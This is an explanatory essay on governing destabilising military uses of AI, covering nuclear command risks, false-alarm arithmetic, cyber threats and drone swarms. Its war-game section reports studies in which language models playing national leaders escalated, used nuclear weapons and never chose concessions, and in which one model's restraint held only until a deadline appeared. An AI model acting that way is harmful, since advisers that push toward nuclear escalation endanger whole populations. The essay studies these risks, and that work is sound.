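# International Regimes for the Most Destabilising Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence

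## Military AI, strategic stability and arms control: the background

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once needed human judgement, such as recognising images or drawing up plans. Armed forces use it for tasks with very different stakes. Some programs schedule truck repairs by learning from maintenance records which parts tend to fail and ordering spares before the trucks break down. AI can also help officers judge whether a nuclear attack is under way by searching radar and satellite data for signs of a missile launch. A mistake in the repair schedule leaves a truck idle, but a mistake in the warning system could lead a head of government, with only minutes to decide, to fire nuclear missiles at a country that had not attacked.

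Strategists call some military uses of AI destabilising because of dangers such as false warnings, and proposals for international limits therefore concentrate on a few uses. Most military AI is for more routine tasks, such as scheduling repairs. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, found that defence ministries, despite their ambitious published strategies, mostly sought quick gains in areas such as logistics and predictive maintenance. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, listed uses that include mission planning, recruitment, telemedicine and finance. Few governments would see the point of a ban that covered all of these.

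### Strategic stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Between nuclear powers, that loss would come from retaliation, so deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines hidden at sea and missiles on moving trucks provide this capability because an attacker cannot be sure of finding them all. When both sides have it, neither can protect its cities from destruction, even by striking first. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability.

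Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for new weapons (arms race stability). The economist Thomas Schelling explained the theory of crisis stability at length in 1960. Suppose two countries each have nuclear weapons that the other could destroy on the ground. In a crisis, one government fears that the other is about to strike. It does not want war, but it would rather fire its missiles than lose them. The other government can reason the same way and knows that its rival can too, which gives it a further reason to hurry. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". He argued that it could turn a crisis into war, whatever had caused the crisis. He never claimed that it was the main cause of war, as Acton (2013) points out in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*.

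Acton thinks arms races arise from the same fear that can lead a state to fire first, which is that its weapons would not survive an attack. A state with this fear can fire its weapons within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, move them within months or build new ones over years. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases, and dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and the news seems to have contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba.

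Following this reasoning, Cold War negotiators came to judge weapons by whether they preserved mutual vulnerability, as Kurita describes in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*. They considered inaccurate long-range missiles stabilising because these could hit only cities and so were useful only for retaliation. They considered missile defences and missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads destabilising because both threatened the other side's ability to strike back. Better precision or defence could therefore make a weapon more dangerous, and the same can be true of AI that improves a sensor or speeds up an interceptor.

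Cold War analysts also built mathematical models of who would gain by firing first. The models covered missile silo hardness and warhead accuracy because analysts could quantify them. They left out emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication, which Acton considers just as relevant to a decision to pre-empt. AI that advises commanders directly affects these factors. *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) accordingly lists miscalculation and unintended escalation among the main risks of such AI.

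Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse objected in 1988 that the concept of strategic stability treated war as the result of a misunderstanding, when states go to war over politics. Acton grants that politics drives most conflicts, but replies that once a conflict has become severe, it is still far better if nobody feels pressed to fire first. That seems right, though it makes strategic stability a narrower good than official speeches suggest. Governments also use the term differently. In Acton's account, American officials mostly used it in the narrow sense, Russian officials stretched it to cover the balance of conventional forces, and Chinese writers doubted that it fitted two powers as unequal as China and the United States then were. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds a historical reason for doubt, which is that Schelling and the United States pursued nuclear coercion alongside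 stability, even though the two aims conflict.

A more important problem for AI is that a technology could leave both sides' nuclear forces secure and still make war between them more likely. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder observed that if both sides know a nuclear exchange would be suicidal, either may feel freer to start a conventional war, which scholars call the stability-instability paradox. Kurita argues that the paradox still operates, and that rivals who respond to it by preparing for limited uses of force can end up raising the risk of nuclear use.

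### Regimes, arms control and the laws of war

A regime is the set of rules, norms, institutions and procedures by which states govern one issue, with or without a treaty. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished principles (beliefs about facts and causes), norms (general rights and obligations), rules (specific commands and prohibitions) and procedures for making collective decisions. These elements form a regime when states' expectations converge around them.

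The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons has principles, norms, rules and procedures. Its members believe that more nuclear-armed states would make the world more dangerous, and they accept a general duty not to help the weapons spread. Inspectors check nuclear material under detailed rules, and the parties meet every five years to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Krasner treated new rules or procedures as changes within a regime, and new principles or norms as a change of the regime itself. This distinction is useful for a fast-moving technology because states could rewrite the technical rules often without changing the regime's purpose.

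Arms control is agreed restraint between states on the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. It can govern the number of weapons, their location and how ready they are to fire. Disarmament aims to reduce or abolish weapons, on the view that they are a major cause of war. Arms control aims at security, and Larsen (2009) notes in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security* that it can even allow increases in some weapons if they make a crisis safer. For example, two rivals might agree to replace missiles in exposed silos with a larger number on submarines. A supporter of disarmament would see this as a defeat, but Schelling could have seen it as progress, since he described arms control in *The Future of Arms Control* as collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely, less costly to prepare for and more limited if it came.

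The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, regulate how armed forces fight once a conflict has begun. Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. These duties apply whatever the weapon. Much of the debate about military AI concerns whether it can help commanders fulfil them or will make violations more likely. But a lawful use of AI can still be destabilising. A missile-warning program, for example, does not carry out attacks, so it could satisfy all these duties and still help to start a nuclear war.

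States can commit to restraint through instruments of different legal force. A treaty binds its parties under international law, so a state that breaks it acts illegally even if no court can punish it. A political declaration is a public promise without legal obligation, and a government that breaks it loses reputation and trust. A confidence-building measure, such as notification, data exchange or a hotline, reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Its legal force depends on whether states put it in a treaty or a political document.

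The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, was a political declaration that also covered a treaty and a confidence-building measure. In it, the two governments promised new talks aimed at removing incentives for a nuclear first strike. They also said they would finish START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear arms, within the year. As a confidence-building measure, they agreed to tell each other every January how they planned to change the numbers of those arms. They did not sign START until July 1991, but this broke no law because the promised date was only a political commitment. The treaty's limits became legally binding once it was in force.

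Arms control can have practical effect without being legally binding. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow made parallel pledges, without a treaty, to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons. Larsen cites these pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, among the best-known examples of informal arms control.

### What military AI consists of

Persi Paoli and colleagues stress that AI is a family of techniques, and most current military systems combine a few of them. Image recognition finds vehicles or people in drone and satellite footage. Language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text, summarise reports and answer questions, and some command systems use them to suggest options. Autonomous navigation lets a drone or an uncrewed boat keep going when an enemy jams its radio link. Planning agents work out the steps to a goal within set constraints, and newer versions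 carry out some of those steps using other software.

Engineers build these parts into larger products. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Neither idea is new. For years, navies have used automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and the American military planned transport with a program called DART during the Gulf War of 1991. According to Maas and colleagues, the Pentagon's research agency claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. The agency was assessing its own spending, but the claim shows how early logistics became a serious use of AI.

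Military projects funded many of the early advances in computing. In the 1980s, the United States spent $1 billion over ten years on a Strategic Computing Initiative that aimed at full machine intelligence but did not achieve it. Most of the technology underlying military AI is now civilian in origin. Technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use. For example, a program that routes supply convoys may be a modified version of one that routes parcels. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Dutch government set up, attributes the rapid pace of innovation to private investment as well as military demand.

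Sceptics conclude that AI will be exceptionally hard to control. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, set out the argument that no government will give up the technology itself, because AI has countless civilian uses while landmines and missiles have few. This is a strong argument against banning AI from armed forces altogether, but a much weaker one against limiting a particular use. A state can keep image recognition in its hospitals and warehouses and still agree to keep it out of decisions to launch weapons.

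Not every commercial AI product can readily be used as a weapon. Maas and colleagues describe how military buyers run into export controls, mismatched development methods and demands for robustness that consumer software never had to meet. These obstacles slow adoption, which may give diplomats some time, but they do little to slow invention. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules.

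### The question of adaptive governance

In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee the need for change. By the time the need is plain, industries and armed forces depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Azure Forum's *Emerging AI governance for international security* applies this Collingridge dilemma to AI. Even rules introduced in time can become outdated. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes this criticism of existing approaches to autonomous weapons, which rely on fixed rules and predate modern AI, whose decisions are hard to interpret.

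Adaptive governance is rule-making with built-in procedures for revising rules as technology, evidence and risks change. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lead author of the 2023 study of catastrophic risk, did much to apply it to the gravest dangers of military AI. He worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. According to CSER's page *Matthijs Maas*, he researched adaptive global governance for extreme technological risks there, with a focus on regimes for high-stakes uses of AI.

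Matthijs Maas, a research associate at CSER, became interested in AI arms control through the history of nuclear accidents. In the CSER interview *Matthijs Maas, Research Associate*, he recalls reading Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, a history of near-misses in Cold War nuclear forces, and concluding that even highly skilled operators might not make accidents rare enough when the stakes were so high. By 2016 he was speaking at a CSER conference on the lessons of nuclear non-proliferation for AI arms control. At the centre, he later studied what states should do in the meantime if they cannot agree on comprehensive rules for high-risk AI, and, if they do agree, how they can keep the agreement from weakening or being bypassed by advances in AI. He added that the machine learning of the day could be enough to cause a catastrophe, without any future breakthrough, if someone built it unsafely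 into nuclear command.

Rivals value arms control largely because it makes each of them more predictable to the other, and a rule that is easy to revise is also easier to weaken. Revision procedures therefore have to keep a rule current without giving a dissatisfied party an easy way out of it.

### When a use is destabilising

A military use of AI is destabilising if it raises the chance of war between major powers, of escalation, or of mass casualties. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can be intentional, inadvertent, accidental or provoked by a third party. This definition covers more than strategic stability because of Snyder's paradox. A use that makes conventional war between nuclear powers more likely is dangerous even when both sides' nuclear forces are safe.

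Scholars of catastrophic risk set a much higher bar for mass casualties than the test for destabilising uses does. Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least one million people, across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. In 2023 they judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near term, given what states could produce and afford, and that AI linked to nuclear weapons carried a significantly higher risk. The test for destabilising uses sets no minimum number of deaths, so a drone swarm that could kill tens of thousands of people in one city would meet it.

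The truck-repair program is not destabilising, although good logistics help an army to mobilise and so make a tempting target. A ship's automatic gun is not destabilising in ordinary service either, because although it is lethal and can act without an operator, it fires at missiles already on their way. Early warning is harder to classify. An AI system would make nuclear war less likely if it produced fewer false alarms than the system it replaced, but more likely if officers trusted it too much. Whether a use is destabilising depends on the particular use and the forces around it, and can change when an engineer updates the software.

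## How AI in and around nuclear forces could lead to war

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people that warn of attack, order nuclear use and prevent unauthorised use. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, the analysts who interpret their data, the leader who can order a launch and the crews who would carry it out. AI could become part of this system, help an enemy attack it, or change the military balance around it. Maas and colleagues describe six pathways by which these uses could lead to nuclear war. They also describe four routes of escalation, taken from the scholar James Johnson.

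Escalation is intentional when a government knowingly takes a more dangerous step because it expects to gain from it. For example, a government that believed its software had located all of a rival's missiles might destroy them first. Escalation is inadvertent when leaders act on wrong information, for example by firing in response to a false warning. It is accidental when human and machine errors combine to cause a launch that no properly informed leader decided on. It is catalytic when a third party provokes it, for instance by breaking into one country's warning network and planting signs of an attack by another.

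A rule that prevents one route to war can leave another open. If a state requires a human to approve every launch, a software fault cannot fire a missile by itself, but a misinformed president can still order a launch.

### Automated launch decisions and the Perimeter system

The most direct pathway to war would be to give software part of the launch decision. An AI system could take in data from satellites and radars and authorise a launch itself, or it could wait for a human order and then choose the targets and the pattern of attack without supervision. If the software could authorise a launch, a false alarm could lead to a nuclear strike before anyone could question it. If it chose the targets, a leader might order a limited retaliatory strike and get a much wider one.

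The Soviet Union came close to automating the launch decision late in the Cold War, before modern machine learning. It deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which it could switch on during a crisis. Once active, Perimeter would launch the Soviet nuclear arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues treat it as semi-automatic because it still included a few human operators.

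Perimeter was meant to give leaders less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning, because they could trust that retaliation would follow even if an attack destroyed the capital. But the conditions for launch could arise without a war, for example if an industrial explosion resembled an attack while a fault cut the line to the capital. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London cites experiments suggesting that automated systems make nuclear threats more credible because humans have less control over those systems. A government could therefore come to see the loss of control as an advantage.

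Governments keep the details of nuclear command secret, so there is little public evidence about their current plans. In 2023, Maas and colleagues found few states with any serious interest in automating launch decisions. Some American commentators had called for an AI-supported Dead Hand, but senior defence officials had rejected the idea, and Chinese military AI programmes did not seem to focus on automated launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use.

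Autonomy has gone further in the vehicles that carry the weapons. Russia has invested in Poseidon, an autonomous underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, although the drone's ability to steer itself does not mean that a machine decides when to launch it. Language models could also influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists.

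### False alarms and decisions under time pressure

AI can contribute to a launch even if it has no authority to order one. A warning program might sort sensor data, estimate whether a missile is on its way and recommend a response, while a human makes the decision. Maas and colleagues worry that AI will speed up conflicts and leave leaders less time to decide. A leader with less time has to rely more on the program's estimate, and even a very accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is extremely rare.

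Suppose, as an illustration, that a warning system reviews 10,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and forest fires, and wrongly reports 0.1% of them as attacks. That makes ten false alarms a year. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century and the system detects it 99% of the time. Over a century, the system would raise 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real (0.99 ÷ 1,000.99). An officer who knew only that the system detects 99% of attacks might still take an alarm as near-proof of one.

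The same arithmetic gives the effect of better equipment. All the figures below are invented.

| Warning system | False alarms per century | Real alarms per century | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.99 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 | About 1 in 100 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.001% | 10 | 0.99 | About 1 in 11 |
| Two independent sensors, each with a rate of 0.1%, that must agree | 1 | 0.98 | About 1 in 2 |

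Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and better software could make it worse. Officers who saw ten false alarms a year would learn to doubt them. If there were only one every ten years, an officer could serve for years before seeing one, and it would come from a system that had never been wrong in that officer's experience. Yet if a real attack came once a century, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. The danger depends on the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on each one. If a hundredfold cut in false alarms made leaders a thousand times more likely to act on each one, the danger would grow tenfold.

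In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. An officer who trusted the equipment more might have reported an attack.

In the last row of the table, a second sensor greatly reduces false alarms, but that row assumes that the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If one AI program interprets the data from both, a single flaw in the program can set off both alarms. In the worst case, the second sensor would remove no false alarms. Officers would believe that an alarm had been confirmed, though only about one in a thousand would be real, as with a single sensor.

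The sociologist Charles Perrow addressed such failures in his normal accident theory in the 1980s. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems where parts interact in complex ways and there is little time to stop a failure from spreading. Maas and colleagues draw on this theory to warn that extra automation, including fail-safe devices, can raise the overall risk by making a system more complex and harder to understand.

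*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports broad agreement among its 14 experts that machine learning systems are brittle, meaning they can fail badly in conditions only slightly different from those in their training. An enemy might also fool them with a simple trick on a sensor. Nuclear warning is especially hard because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack from which software could learn. Designers have to rely on tests and simulations, which a real attack may not resemble.

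### The case that AI could make warning safer

Despite these weaknesses, people might not do better without AI. The false alarms of the Cold War happened without machine learning, and the SIPRI contributors accepted that AI could bring major improvements in the nuclear field. A program that cut false alarms from 1,000 a century to ten would give leaders hundreds fewer chances to make a fatal mistake, provided that officers remained sceptical of the ten that were left.

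AI could also give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. If analysts needed ten minutes to identify a launch and software needed two (again, invented figures), a leader would gain eight minutes to consult advisers, call the rival government or wait for radar to confirm the satellite data. The leader would not get those minutes if the government used the faster analysis to prepare a faster launch, and a rival that expected this might hurry as well.

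The online forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes a more ambitious proposal. It suggests that future nuclear treaties might let a third party's AI system veto escalation by humans, but never start or increase it. This would guard against a panicked leader. However, an enemy who learned how to trigger the veto could block retaliation to a real attack and so undermine second-strike capability. Nuclear powers are unlikely to accept that risk.

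Several SIPRI contributors argued that AI mostly aggravates well-known nuclear risks, so old remedies such as lower alert levels would still help. This is persuasive on false alarms, since a state that does not need to fire within minutes can survive a bad warning, whatever software produced it. The argument for using AI in warning systems is therefore strongest where the software separately checks data that people still examine themselves, and where secure submarines allow a leader to wait.

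### Power grids, false information and cyber attacks

AI can also endanger nuclear forces from outside the command system. Maas and colleagues credit the researchers Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae with the point that new technology in peripheral systems can indirectly affect nuclear risk. These systems include electrical grids, computers that hold relevant intelligence, and the vehicles that transport or deliver warheads. For example, a program that switches power between regions based on electricity demand could misread a surge during a crisis and cut the supply to an early-warning radar. Officers would lose some of their radar coverage and be unable to tell whether a fault or an enemy was the cause. A rule that covered only launch software would not apply to this program.

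Leaders learn about a crisis from news reports, intelligence summaries and social media as well as from military sensors. AI can add convincing forgeries to all of these. A forged video of a rival leader ordering mobilisation could spread before analysts had time to examine it, and leaders might then escalate on false information. A third country could produce the forgery to set two rivals against each other, which would make the escalation catalytic. Maas and colleagues add that disinformation makes it harder for societies to agree on what is true and act together, which could hamper efforts to end a crisis as well as help start one.

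Even if NC3 contains no AI, attackers can use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in its software. The intruder may want only to spy, or to disrupt conventional operations that share communications with nuclear forces. But the victim sees an unknown intruder in a network it needs for retaliation, and it may take days to establish who is responsible and what they intended. If leaders fear they will soon be unable to give orders to their nuclear forces, they have a reason to give those orders early.

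AI can also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses. In 2023, Maas and colleagues thought it unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, and they saw no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons. The effect on nuclear stability depends partly on which side benefits more, because a state that expects attackers to win has a stronger incentive to strike first in cyberspace.

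### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

In the sixth pathway, AI affects the wider military balance by threatening the hidden weapons that second-strike capability depends on. AI could search sonar recordings for the faint sound of a submarine, or satellite images for missile trucks under trees, and autonomous drones could then follow whatever it found. If a state could track all of a rival's hidden weapons, both sides would have the incentives to strike first that Schelling described.

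There are serious technical doubts about whether AI could reliably find and track nuclear forces. Maas and colleagues report the argument that machine learning suits nuclear targeting poorly because developers cannot collect enough reliable images of targets such as mobile launchers. A state can also hide its launchers, move them and build decoys. A drone that detects a submarine must then follow it for weeks without losing its sound or being stopped by an escort.

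An attacker would also need to destroy almost every weapon at once. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The enemy's chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so even this implausibly good attacker would probably face retaliation. A cautious government would not take that risk, but an overconfident one might if its software wrongly showed that it had found every launcher.

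Technical doubts also do little to reassure the state that owns the launchers, because it can count a rival's missiles from satellite images but cannot see how good the rival's software is. The SIPRI contributors feared that a nuclear power might change its doctrine or rush untested technology into service merely because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its retaliatory forces. Drones that linger near submarine bases could have the same effect, even if their owner only wanted to watch.

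Competition can also lower safety standards. Maas and colleagues cite the former American official Richard Danzig, who called the premature adoption of unsafe technology by states racing each other "technology roulette". A state that fears for its second-strike capability has an obvious motive to take this risk.

### War games with language models

Nobody has observed AI in a real nuclear crisis, so most of the evidence for these pathways comes from theory and analogy. Researchers have tried to add experimental evidence by using language models in war games, in which players act for governments in a fictional conflict.

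*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment. In each simulation, copies of one language model controlled eight nations for 14 one-day turns. The copies chose from a fixed list of actions, and a separate model worked out the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting situations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at first, sometimes without warning. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear ones were rare, though they occurred with most of the models. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

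That experiment had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used an imaginary crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan to compare the choices of 107 national security experts with those of players simulated by AI models, which they had instructed to behave as much like humans as possible. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The game offered no nuclear options, so it cannot show how experts and models would have differed over nuclear use.

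Payne tested newer models in a game about nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional superpowers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

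In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% of the games reached strategic nuclear threats. Three ended in all-out nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and lost all of those it played against other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against other models.

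The rules of the game explain part of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions would usually have lost territory. Payne concludes that willingness to escalate mattered more than military strength, but a scoring system that rewarded escalation would tend to produce that result.

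Payne also included random accidents, which always raised the level of a nuclear action, by one to three steps. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The forum post on accidental war counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals for the models' behaviour include them. It also calculates that no model chose tactical strikes on military targets, or anything worse, in more than 11% of its actions.

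That figure is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games, because a game counts if either side uses nuclear weapons even once. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a game with 30 decisions would still have about a 45% chance of at least one use. Press coverage also blurred the distinction between nuclear signalling and nuclear use. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. The share with tactical nuclear use also happened to be 95%.

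A small test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, produced much less escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let AI players in a border dispute set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided it when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that the goals of a game cause escalation more than any disposition in the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the choice of moves, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

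In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy says much more about threats and resolve than about ways to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom reach the training text. Both this explanation and League and Dawson's could be true, since a model may have learned many arguments for escalation but produce them only when its instructions require a victory. To separate the causes, League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the available moves.

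Jensen and colleagues asked eight models multiple-choice questions instead of having them play turn by turn. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied the country the model was advising. In the escalation scenarios, the team also added sentences that raised the stakes. Every model answered each of the 9,514 resulting questions five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, all the models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

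The answers were unstable, with all five attempts agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some attempts and neither in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though real differences in strategy may justify part of that gap. Gemini was the most consistent model but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, so consistency did not guarantee restraint. Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to the same questions, so their results do not show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

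The language a model reasons in can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and launching them won outright. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

None of these experiments reproduced a real command system, in which officers check information, lawyers and advisers object, and a leader decides. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI players provide data about language models but very little about nuclear crises that humans control. Jensen and colleagues add that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the general-purpose versions they tested. Some games do include people. The National Security Institute's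 *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis. The exercise tested whether AI could credibly imitate a hostile state, not how far officers would follow an AI adviser.

Because of automation bias, the most important thing to measure is how much such an adviser influences officers' decisions. A model that recommends nuclear threats too often does little harm if officers disregard it, but could do a great deal if they defer to it under pressure. The experiments give good reason to distrust a safety test that uses a single scenario. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline, so a government that had tested it only in open-ended games would have approved it based on restraint that did not hold under time pressure.

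## Drone swarms, cyber operations and battlefield decision support

Few states have nuclear weapons, but many can buy drones, break into foreign networks or use software to choose targets. These uses of AI can therefore spread much further than AI in nuclear command. The test is again whether they make war between major powers, escalation or mass casualties more likely.

### The cost of a swarm attack

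In a drone swarm, the drones share information and coordinate their movements, so one person can direct many of them. Campaigners worry most about swarms of very small drones that would each find and kill one person with an explosive charge. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, estimated the cost of killing 100,000 people this way. Maas and colleagues give his figures, which work as follows:

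1. A mass-produced drone might cost $100.
2. If half the drones succeed, the attacker needs two for each death, at a cost of $200.
3. Transporting and launching the drones doubles the cost to $400 per death.
4. An attack that kills 100,000 people therefore takes 200,000 drones and about $40 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each drone cost $500, the attack would cost $200 million. The 50% success rate also has to account for everything that could go wrong, including faulty drones, bad weather and defenders who shoot back.

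In 2023, Maas and colleagues doubted that drone swarms would cause a catastrophe in the near term, partly because states have cheaper ways to kill on that scale. They put the cost of an American B61 nuclear bomb at $4.9 million and a Minuteman III missile with three warheads at $48.5 million. On cost alone, swarms looked somewhat, though not dramatically, worse than most weapons of mass destruction. This comparison matters less to a government without nuclear weapons, because drones don't require uranium, plutonium or toxins, which are under international controls.

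They also doubted that anyone could make enough drones. In 2019, the defence information company Janes had forecast worldwide purchases of about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Tiny drones would be easier to make in large numbers, but their limited power, range and payload would make them useful for little more than reconnaissance.

Their study defines a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions, ten times the toll in Aguirre's example. By his figures, reaching that threshold would take two million drones and cost $400 million. Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* sets stricter conditions for a global catastrophe, including drones that cost less than $1 each and defences that lag behind them.

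### What the war in Ukraine has changed

The doubts about production now look mistaken. Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The government planned to make 7 million in 2026, while Kyiv Post (2026) reports that most independent estimates pointed to 5 or 6 million. Even 5 million is more than twice the two million drones that Aguirre's method requires for a million deaths. However, Ukraine's army uses up its drones at the front, so an attacker planning a massacre would need a separate stockpile.

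Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Software can now guide some of them over the last stretch of flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Aguirre's 50% success rate falls between these ranges. At 15%, his attack would cost about $133 million, and at 75%, about $27 million. But flying into a vehicle a pilot has already chosen is much easier than finding a person in a city, and a hit does not always kill.

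Most of the drones in Ukraine still rely on a human to choose the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot selects a target, and the drone locks on and flies the last 500 metres by itself. Even this limited autonomy was rare at first. Of the nearly 2 million drones Kyiv ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

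Russia may have gone further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise and choose targets, but none of the communications equipment that an operator would need. In battle, the drones seemed to select targets independently and coordinate as a group using visual markings. Part of this evidence comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, and none of it shows that the drone can reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Bondar reports that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

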